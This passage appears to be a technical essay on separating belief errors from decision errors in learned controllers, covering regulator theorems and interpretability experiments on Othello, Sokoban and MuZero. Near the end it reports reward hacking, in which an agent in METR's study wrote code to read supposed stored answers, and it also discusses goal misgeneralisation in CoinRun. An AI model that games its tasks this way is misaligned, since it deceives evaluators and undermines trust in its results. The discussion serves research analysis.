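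How much of the loss comes from the world model and how much from the decision rule depends on what the second action earns. If it always earns 10, a correct world model would have led the controller to choose it, so the whole loss comes from the world model. If it never earns anything, a correct world model would have changed nothing, so the whole loss comes from the rule, which leaves out the third action. Any split in between is also possible. The controller never tries the second action, so its record is the same in every case. Even an observer who knows the decision rule and the world model exactly can do no better than attribute half the loss to each, which may be wrong by as much as 5 out of 10.

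The missing information here is about the world, and someone can get it by trying the second action repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues also show that someone can recover the effect of the wrong beliefs, to within a known error, by running the same decision rule with a perfect world model and measuring the results. This works for a controller whose world model engineers can replace. An end-to-end controller may have no world model to replace, so it isn't clear what $J^\circ$ means in that case.

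The definition can also give odd results. In another example from the paper, the first two of three actions earn nothing and the third earns a lot. The world model is correct except that it predicts a tiny reward for the first action. The decision rule is to take the second action if the model predicts any reward for the first, and otherwise the third. Correcting the tiny error would eliminate the loss, so the definition attributes the whole loss to the world model, though most engineers would blame the rule. The two brackets measure how much correcting the beliefs would help if the rule stayed the same, which is useful but not quite the same as finding the flaw.

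### What the good regulator theorem proves

All these examples assume that the controller has a process model of some kind. Leveson's theory requires one, and she cites a theorem in support. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that no controller can control a system well without a model of it.

In their set-up, the system does something, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

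$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. If a regulator responds to the same event in different ways, and these responses lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by shifting towards the response whose outcome is already more common, so it isn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

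That claim is much weaker than the title suggests. For the airliner's brake unit, the rule might be to brake if the aircraft has landed and not otherwise. In STAMP, this rule is the control algorithm. The theorem gives no reason to think that the unit also has a separate belief that the aircraft has landed, or that it can predict anything.

The rule may be the same response to every event, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that such a constant policy would count as a model under this theorem. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good control, since a car that always crashes in the same way has perfectly predictable outcomes. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex. This is a large exception, because trained networks are often more complex than their task requires.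 *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are unlikely to hold in realistic settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a replacement with far weaker assumptions. They consider the combined states of a controller and its environment, and look for a set $R$ of combinations from which things stay acceptable for ever. If such a set exists and isn't empty, the controller is a good regulator. An observer can then interpret the controller, when its internal state is $x$, as believing that the environment is in one of the states

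$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs change as they should when the controller acts and receives new input, although the controller may forget some information. In this sense, every good regulator can be said to have a model.

However, the attributed beliefs depend on what the observer chooses to count as the controller, what she takes it to be trying to achieve and which set $R$ she uses. The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take the interpretation seriously. The same theorem gives a much richer model for a detective who rules out suspects one by one.

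Under this way of attributing beliefs, if the environment's true state were among those in $\psi(x)$, the combination would be in $R$, and no accident could follow as long as the controller and the environment kept working as described. So if an accident does follow under those conditions, the true state was not among those the controller supposedly thought possible. This description therefore attributes every such accident to a false belief and none to a flaw in the control algorithm. The theorem supports describing controllers in terms of beliefs, but this description can't separate STAMP's two lists.

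### What skill at many goals reveals

An engineer can learn more about a controller by changing its goal. Suppose the lane-keeping controller accepts a target position $r$ and steers by $u = -K(\hat{x} - r)$. If the engineer moves the target by one unit, the steering command jumps by $K$ before any new measurement arrives. If it jumps by 0.8, then $K = 0.8$, and the earlier equations give $L = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and a believed factor of $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 1.2$. This one change identifies both gains and the belief about the car, provided that the controller has this form.

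Richens and colleagues prove something similar without assuming any particular form. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its transition probabilities stay fixed, there are at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences.
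- For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

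For example, if $P = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true value. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof infers probabilities from the controller's choices between alternatives. Suppose that a car skids with probability 0.3 when it brakes hard at a certain speed on a wet road. Its controller can meet its goal either by pressing button A and then skidding at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or by pressing button B and then skidding more than $k$ times. The first press shows which alternative it is pursuing. For $k = 2$, the chance of skidding at most $k$ times is 38%, so a competent controller presses B. For $k = 3$, the chance is 65%, so it presses A. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. More attempts make the estimate finer. A controller that isn't quite optimal may switch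 a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem, since the recovered model can predict how the environment will respond to actions. But if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next action, its choices put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Many safety functions may be close to this, including a controller that only has to choose between braking and not braking. The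 theorem also does not apply to a controller with one fixed goal, such as Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone, because nobody can give it a different one.

The theorem also doesn't recover everything that STAMP includes in a process model. The recovered model describes how the environment changes, but it doesn't include an estimate of the present state, because the agent observes that state directly. The Mars Polar Lander's fatal error was in an estimate of this kind, about whether it had landed. Richens and colleagues also caution that although the policy encodes the model, this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

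More importantly for accident analysis, the theorem recovers the truth about the environment, up to an error, and not the agent's beliefs, which may be false. It assumes the agent is competent, which guarantees that those beliefs are close to the truth. Richens and colleagues also offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, by assuming that the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to that model. In STAMP's terms, this variant lets the analyst find a flaw in the process model, but only by assuming that the control algorithm has no serious flaw.

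The paper compares its method, which infers a model from a policy and a goal, with two older procedures. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. An investigator of a trained network usually has only the policy, plus the reward as a rough guide to the goal.

### Extensions and objections from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. Random choice makes the estimate less accurate and requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough.

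The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never has any idea where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. After placing its bet with the first action, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, and it may achieve a goal without knowing it. The extension therefore doesn't supply the missing estimate of the present state. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

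*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It considers agents that bet on future observations when they can't see the full state. An agent whose memory treats two histories as the same when they call for different predictions will inevitably lose some bets, so an agent that does well on average must keep such histories apart. An aircraft controller that bet well on its next wheel-speed reading, for example, would have to remember something that distinguished a landing from a continuing descent. Offering an agent the same bet at several thresholds also reveals the probabilities it assigns. In the case of the car that didn't brake, this would show whether the controller put the pedestrian's chance of stepping out at 0.02 or 0.2, since the two estimates would lead it to accept different odds. But a network that turns camera images into pedal commands has no way to take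 a bet.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, and prove that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any standard of performance there is a sufficiently long goal on which it falls short. They therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent performs well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its choices yield an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, whatever it does elsewhere.

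In one test, Lu and colleagues set agents two tasks in a maze with 625 states. The agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door, which lay on transitions that had passed the check. In the other task, a pen and paper lay on transitions that had failed it, and the agents behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This is encouraging, but the agents planned with an explicit model they had been given, so the test doesn't show that the method would work as well on an end-to-end network. The check also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance.

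Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. So the agent may have planned sensibly with that false model or badly with a more accurate one. For transitions that haven't passed their check, Lu and colleagues decline to say whether bad behaviour comes from a planning error or an inaccurate world model. An accident investigator is most likely to care about these transitions, because accidents usually happen where the controller was not competent.

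## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Behaviour alone is usually consistent with several combinations of belief and rule. With a neural network, researchers can also look at the activations. If they find the activations that represent a belief, they can test for functional separation by changing them and checking whether the network then acts as if the new belief were true.

Researchers have edited the activations of game-playing networks and language models, and the edits often work. But they sometimes find a plan or a partly made decision in the activations instead of a belief. Even when engineers build a network with a separate model of the world, that model's errors can still depend on how the network makes decisions.

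### Reading a belief and changing it

The usual way to find a belief is to train a probe. A researcher runs the network on many examples for which she already knows some fact, such as whether a square on a board is empty, and records the activations. She then trains a small model to predict the fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h$$

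where $h$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights for that answer. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. The weights also suggest how to change the belief, because adding $w_k$ to $h$ raises the score of answer $k$.

An accurate probe shows only that the information is somewhere in the activations. The network may never use it, or the probe may have computed it from other information. So the researcher also has to edit the activations to represent a different belief and check that the network's new action suits that belief. A change in action alone isn't enough, because damaging a network also changes what it does. Random edits of a similar size should have much less effect.

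### The Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game where two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares the players chose, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorised games, because a network trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

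The list of moves doesn't show the colours of the discs, since a move can flip discs far from the square played. The board therefore serves as a process model, and the rule for which moves are legal is the closest thing to a control algorithm.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which misread more than 20% of the squares. A two-layer probe misread only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misread about 26% when they applied it to an untrained network, so the probe alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

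They then edited the board one square at a time. Starting from the activations $x$, they moved them in small steps in whatever direction made the probe report the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The researchers had to repeat the edit layer after layer. If they changed only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, because that layer also uses unedited information about the earlier moves. An engineer would have the same trouble overwriting a variable that a program keeps refreshing from a sensor.

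Li and colleagues scored the edits by comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the network's predictions were almost exactly right for boards unlike any in its training. The network must therefore have been applying something like a general rule to whatever board its activations represented.

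This is good evidence that the board can change while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues did not try the reverse, changing the rule while leaving the board alone. The network's task was to predict legal moves, not to win, so it had no goal and therefore no priorities that someone could mistake for beliefs, as can happen when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

The linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had used them to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work well if they instead classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board, and notes that edits along these linear directions have the same effect on the moves.

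The network's description of a disc therefore changes after every move, even if the disc stays the same colour. This suits the task, because the rule for legal moves depends on which player owns each disc. It also means that an analyst can miss a belief by looking for it in her own terms, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a controller lacks the belief.

### Local rules and partial boards

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on how the network computes the state of the board, argues that it uses many small rules instead of one compact procedure. For example, when a player moves to square A4 and the next two squares in the row aren't empty, one rule marks those two and the one after them as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers then correct it. The researchers also found 610 neurons that respond almost perfectly to sets of board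 patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by only 1.5% on average. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single succinct algorithm.

This finding may look like an argument against a process model, but I'd be misreading STAMP to take it that way.

STAMP does not specify how neatly a controller must work out its beliefs. The rule about A4 updates the board, and the 610 neurons help turn the board into moves, so local rules appear on both sides of the boundary between process model and control algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes the network as updating its board and then using the board to predict moves. In a comment under the 2024 report, one reader points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also looks like a long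 series of local checks when it runs. The local rules matter more for repair, because an engineer may have no single faulty line to fix if each rule has its own exceptions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two Othello games can reach the same board by different moves, and a network that tracks the board should then allow the same continuations in both, which they call compression. If two games reach different boards, the network should allow some continuations in one but not the other, which they call distinction. They tested Li and colleagues' network and another that Li and colleagues had trained on games from human championships.

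| Training games | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Legal games when 10% of moves are replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The compression test is strict, because a single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. But the results in the last column are hard to dismiss, because the championship network failed to follow the game even though all the replacement moves were legal. Li and colleagues' probe had decoded the board state from this network with an error of 9.4% at the best layer, so being able to decode the board fairly accurately did not guarantee sound behaviour.

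The difference seems to come from the training data, since random games cover a much wider range of positions than expert games. Recordings of competent drivers or pilots are probably more like the championship games, so a controller trained on them may not contain a process model as clear as the first network's.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a valid turn, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. Yet it scored only 0.10 on compression. Replacing 1% of its turns with other valid turns cut the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%.

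They attribute this to an incoherent map, and the street maps they reconstructed from the networks' routes do contain impossible streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the networks' error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out occasional slips as the explanation, but a network could still have a decent map and a consistently bad way of using it, since they built the maps from the network's outputs.

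In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks reuse their internal models of the world for new tasks. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets. Newton's law gives these forces from the masses and distances. The formula that best fitted the network's predictions was nonsense, and it differed for each of five samples of solar systems.

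Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true board. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues' edits. Further training changes the weights, so a network may fail to reuse its internal board for a new task even though that board determined its moves in the old one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defends the original claim with a wider range of language models, which in some cases matched squares to their places on the board with up to 99% accuracy and no supervision. This is evidence that the models learn the board's layout, but weaker evidence that their moves depend on it.

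The most important point for STAMP is that a network's process model depends on its training task. If two situations call for the same action, training does little to make the network represent them differently. Its process model may then be adequate for its present control algorithm but not for another.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no component built to predict the results of its actions. The agent's memory is a grid that lines up with the squares of the puzzle, and the agent updates it three times before each move.

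Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The probes did far better when trained on the agent's memory than on the raw picture of the puzzle.

For the interventions, the researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

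| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly control what the agent does, but it isn't clear that they change a belief. "A box will leave this square to the right" is a prediction about the world but also a decision, because the box moves only if the agent pushes it. Writing "never" on the short route could mean that the agent now expects the route to be useless or that it has decided against it. The whole puzzle is visible, so there was no hidden fact for the agent to get wrong. Bush and colleagues found a plan, and STAMP's diagram of the controller has no obvious place for one.

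Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar agent in more detail. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the puzzle. They found that 59 of these hold the plan, with separate channels for separate directions. Wiping what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also wiped 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

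The researchers could also see how the agent makes its plan. The network applies small sets of weights around every square to extend paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where a push leads, which STAMP assigns to the process model. When a path hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other, which looks like the work of a control algorithm. The same activations therefore record a path and help determine whether the agent takes it.

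The agent's preference for short routes is even harder to assign to either the control algorithm or the process model. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but longer paths do not have weaker activations. The agent chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The preference is in the weights that extend the paths, which also encode how boxes move. An engineer who changed those weights to alter the preference could easily alter the agent's knowledge of the game too.

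Understanding the agent's mechanism made a targeted repair possible, even though the mechanism doesn't divide into STAMP's control algorithm and process model. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent, which had trained on 10-by-10 puzzles, to solve a 40-by-40 one by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept long paths stable.

They also found that editing the agent's own movements through a probe changed its next action as intended only 20.7% of the time, while editing the relevant channels directly worked 53.2% of the time. The probe had given weight to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the relevant ones. An edit can therefore fail because the probe was poor, even when the network holds and uses the information.

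Eight other channels mostly hold the locations of targets, boxes and the agent, which are much more like beliefs. The success rates above come from edits to plans and next actions. A more direct test of functional separation would edit a target's location in these eight channels and check whether a sensible new plan followed.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent also makes mistakes by moving greedily before its plan has settled, and that extra time to compute raises the success rate by preventing this. Such a mistake involves neither a false belief nor a bad rule in the ordinary sense. STAMP can accommodate it, since Leveson and Thomas put a brake command that comes too late because of processing delays under the control algorithm. But if a probe read the unfinished plan, the mistake might look like a wrong prediction.

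### A default to decline

Language models sometimes give a made-up answer when they lack the information for a correct one. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced one cause of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features influence one another and the answer, then tested the graph by suppressing some features or injecting others.

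*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model it studied declines to answer by default. Features for familiar names inhibit this default, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model may then make up an answer.

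This looks like STAMP's division, with a belief ("I know this") feeding a rule ("decline unless you know"). But the Karpathy error could be a fault in either the process model or the control algorithm, depending on what the feature represents. If it means "this name is familiar", the belief is true and the rule is bad, because recognizing a name doesn't guarantee knowing the answer. If it means "I know the answer", the rule is sensible and the belief is false. Suppressing the feature would bring back the refusal in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It would help to ask two questions about the same person, one that the model can answer and one that it can't. If the feature responds equally to both, "familiar name" is the better label.

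*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that each graph explains one prompt, whereas an explanation based on the weights would apply to every input.

Later work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows a decision interfering with the use of knowledge. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions that it answered with 100% accuracy. When they added a harmful intent to the same questions, accuracy fell to 48.1% because features related to refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. The researchers restored the original accuracy by intervening on this mechanism, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge. The equivalent in a brake controller would be a tendency not to brake that also made its wheel-speed readings less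 accurate. An investigator who saw only the wrong answers might well conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

### Editing agents in 2026

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can edit that text as well as the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares both kinds of edit in a simple grid world. Edits to the written reasoning strongly redirected the agents' preferences among actions, while edits to a hidden representation had much less effect. But that representation predicted how decisive the agent would be, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone edited a belief about the grid itself.

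The agents often acted badly even when they had the information they needed. After they reasoned in writing, their actions fitted their beliefs better, even though probes measured those beliefs less precisely than before. Changes in whether an agent's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes in decision. The paper concludes that errors in estimating the state, in preferences and in selecting an action are distinct sources of failure. This supports separating the control algorithm from the process model in analysis, but it also means that finding a false belief doesn't show that the belief caused the action.

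Editing text can change a belief and a decision at once, because one sentence can contain both, as in "the door is locked, so I should look for a key". *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) deliberately replaces both. A second model evaluates each step that an agent proposes and, if the step looks unhelpful, rewrites the reasoning and the action together. This may be a good way to improve an agent, but an improvement doesn't show whether the belief or the decision was wrong.

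The most convincing edits of beliefs still come from small networks in games, where researchers know the true state in every example and exactly which action a new belief should produce. Probes also work on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work that read city coordinates and the dates of historical events from the activations of the language model Llama-2. But reading such facts does not show that an agent's decisions depend on them.

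### When engineers build the model separately

All the networks so far had to develop their own beliefs or plans. Engineers can instead build a controller with a separate component for predicting what actions will lead to, which ought to make STAMP's division much easier to apply. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, is a well-studied example. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions, which in simplified notation are

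$$z_0 = e(s), \qquad (z_{k+1}, \hat r_k) = g(z_k, a_k), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(z_k)$$

The encoder $e$ turns the situation $s$ into a list of numbers $z_0$. The model $g$ takes these numbers and a possible action $a_k$, and predicts the reward $\hat r_k$ and the next list of numbers. The function $f$ takes any such list, rates how promising each action is ($p_k$), and estimates the total future reward ($v_k$). MuZero chooses a move by searching through sequences of actions inside the model, guided by the outputs of $f$. In STAMP's terms, $e$ and $g$ supply the process model, and the search is most of the control algorithm.

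MuZero trains all three functions together. It takes a stretch of real play, runs the model through the same actions, and adds up three errors at each step:

$$\sum_k \left[\ell(\hat r_k, r_k) + \ell(v_k, v_k^{\text{target}}) + \ell(p_k, p_k^{\text{search}})\right]$$

The predicted reward should match the real one, the predicted value should match a later, better estimate, and the suggested actions should match those the search preferred. No term in this sum compares $z_{k+1}$ with what the game actually looked like next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the transition model as having no explicit target of its own.

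The theory behind this is called value equivalence. For a policy $\pi$, a model $P$ of how the world changes and a value function $V$, define

$$(T_P^\pi V)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The total $T_P^\pi V$ is the value of the next step, plus whatever follows, if the controller uses policy $\pi$. A learned model $\hat P$ is value-equivalent to the true model $P$ if $T_{\hat P}^\pi V = T_P^\pi V$ for every policy and value function in some chosen set. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these totals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training this way.

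Suppose a car braking on a wet bend skids to the left with probability 0.1 and to the right with probability 0.1. Any skid costs 100, so the expected cost is 20. A model that predicts a skid to the right with probability 0.2, and never one to the left, also gives 20, so training on value alone would not correct it. Then the city opens a cycle lane on the left, and an engineer raises the cost of a skid in that direction to 1,000. The true expected cost is now 110, but the model still gives 20. The engineer changed only the priorities, but that change made the existing error in the process model dangerous.

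MuZero's model also depends on the policy that collected its training data. He et al. trained 80 agents across three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. Over a few steps, the models predicted rewards for the agents' own behaviour very accurately. The errors grew with the number of steps predicted, and they were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

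He and colleagues then kept the process model but changed the control algorithm, removing the learned suggestions about promising actions so that the search began with no preference among them. With the learned model, this free search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than with a perfect model. Further measurements in the pole task suggest that the learned suggestions help by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate, as well as by saving time.

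Separating the modules therefore does not guarantee that each error belongs to only one of them. The model already made mistakes about unusual actions, but they did little harm while the old search avoided those actions. A STAMP analyst could reasonably blame an incomplete process model, or blame the new search for relying on predictions the model had never learned to make, and the two components are unsafe only in combination.

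In turn, the control algorithm can hide flaws in the process model as well as expose them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) also finds that MuZero's model becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but that MuZero still plays well because planning corrects some of the errors.

A separate model does make the errors easier to measure. He et al. could replace the learned model with a perfect one and run the same search, which is the comparison Zhu et al. recommend for dividing up a loss. They could do this because a simulated task has exact rules, but nobody has a perfect model of a public road.

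Engineers could also train the model to predict more than value. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* required the model to reconstruct what the game looked like, which made it possible to inspect the model's predictions. It found better internal states in board games than in Atari games. Realistic predictions don't guarantee safety, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a visually accurate model can still miss the details that matter for reward. But training a model to describe the world as well can teach it to distinguish a left skid from a right skid before anyone decides that the difference matters.

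## Experiments that tell a wrong belief from a wrong decision by behaviour

An analyst who can't look inside a network can still correct its information, ask it what it believes, and give it a different goal. These tests can rule out some explanations that would otherwise fit its behaviour equally well. They work best on language models, which take instructions and answer questions.

Researchers have used parts of this test to show that some models act unsafely even when they have the right information and, if asked, draw the right conclusion from it. But in the most closely studied case, the model's stated beliefs also shifted towards ones that would justify its action, so its process model and control algorithm probably did not fail independently.

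### The test and its possible results

Suppose a neural network has replaced the airliner's brake unit and fails to brake after the aircraft lands on a wet runway. The analyst reruns the landing in a simulator with a clear touchdown signal. This turns one of Thomas's Class 2 scenarios, where the input is inadequate, into a possible Class 1 scenario, where the input is right. If the network can answer questions, she also asks it whether the aircraft has landed. Then she keeps the signals the same and changes the goal, for example from sparing the brakes to stopping in the shortest distance.

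With the goal $g$ written separately, the simplified controller from earlier becomes

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = A(m_t, g)$$

Correcting the information changes the input $o_t$, asking a question is an attempt to read the process model $m_t$, and giving a new instruction changes $g$.

| Change | Result | Likely meaning in STAMP's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the information | The unsafe action stops | The action depended on a false belief, so the process model or its feedback was flawed |
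| Correct the information | The action continues, and the controller reports the true state | The control algorithm is flawed |
| Correct the information | The action continues, and the controller reports the false state | The controller updates its process model badly |
| Change the goal | The action changes, but the reported belief doesn't | The action served the old goal, and the goal can change without disturbing the belief |
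| Change the goal | The reported belief changes too | The process model depends on the goal, so repairing one may alter the other |
| Change the goal | Neither changes | The control algorithm ignores the stated goal |

It is easy to read too much into the first row, because an agent can hold a false belief and also make a bad decision. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a programming task in which the agent often assumed that answers were stored within its reach, though none existed, and wrote code to read them. Telling the agent this would probably have stopped the attempt, but the agent would have been just as ready to cheat on the next task.

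### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

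Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. They write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. This is close to STAMP's division if we count the goal as part of the control algorithm.

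But a wrong belief could also make the agent run to the right. The agent may be seeking the coin and expecting it at the end of the level, where it always used to be. Langosco and colleagues allow for something like this when they introduce the example, writing that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position.

Their formal definition doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It scores each possible reward $R$ by how well it explains the agent's path $\tau$:

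$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is how plausible the reward was beforehand, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take that path. The formula has no term for a false belief. Adding a belief $b$ allows cases such as

$$p(\tau \mid R_{\text{coin}}, b_{\text{coin at end}}) = p(\tau \mid R_{\text{end}}, b_{\text{true}})$$

An agent that seeks the coin but wrongly believes it is at the end of the level takes the same path as an agent that seeks the end of the level and has no false beliefs.

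The coin is on the screen when the agent passes it, so the game already supplies the correct information. An agent that was looking for the coin and recognised it should stop. The two main explanations are that the agent doesn't recognise a coin that isn't beside the end wall, or that it recognises the coin but isn't seeking it. The analyst can't ask the agent which is true or give it another goal. These agents also had no memory, so an agent that reached the end and found nothing couldn't remember that it had looked there.

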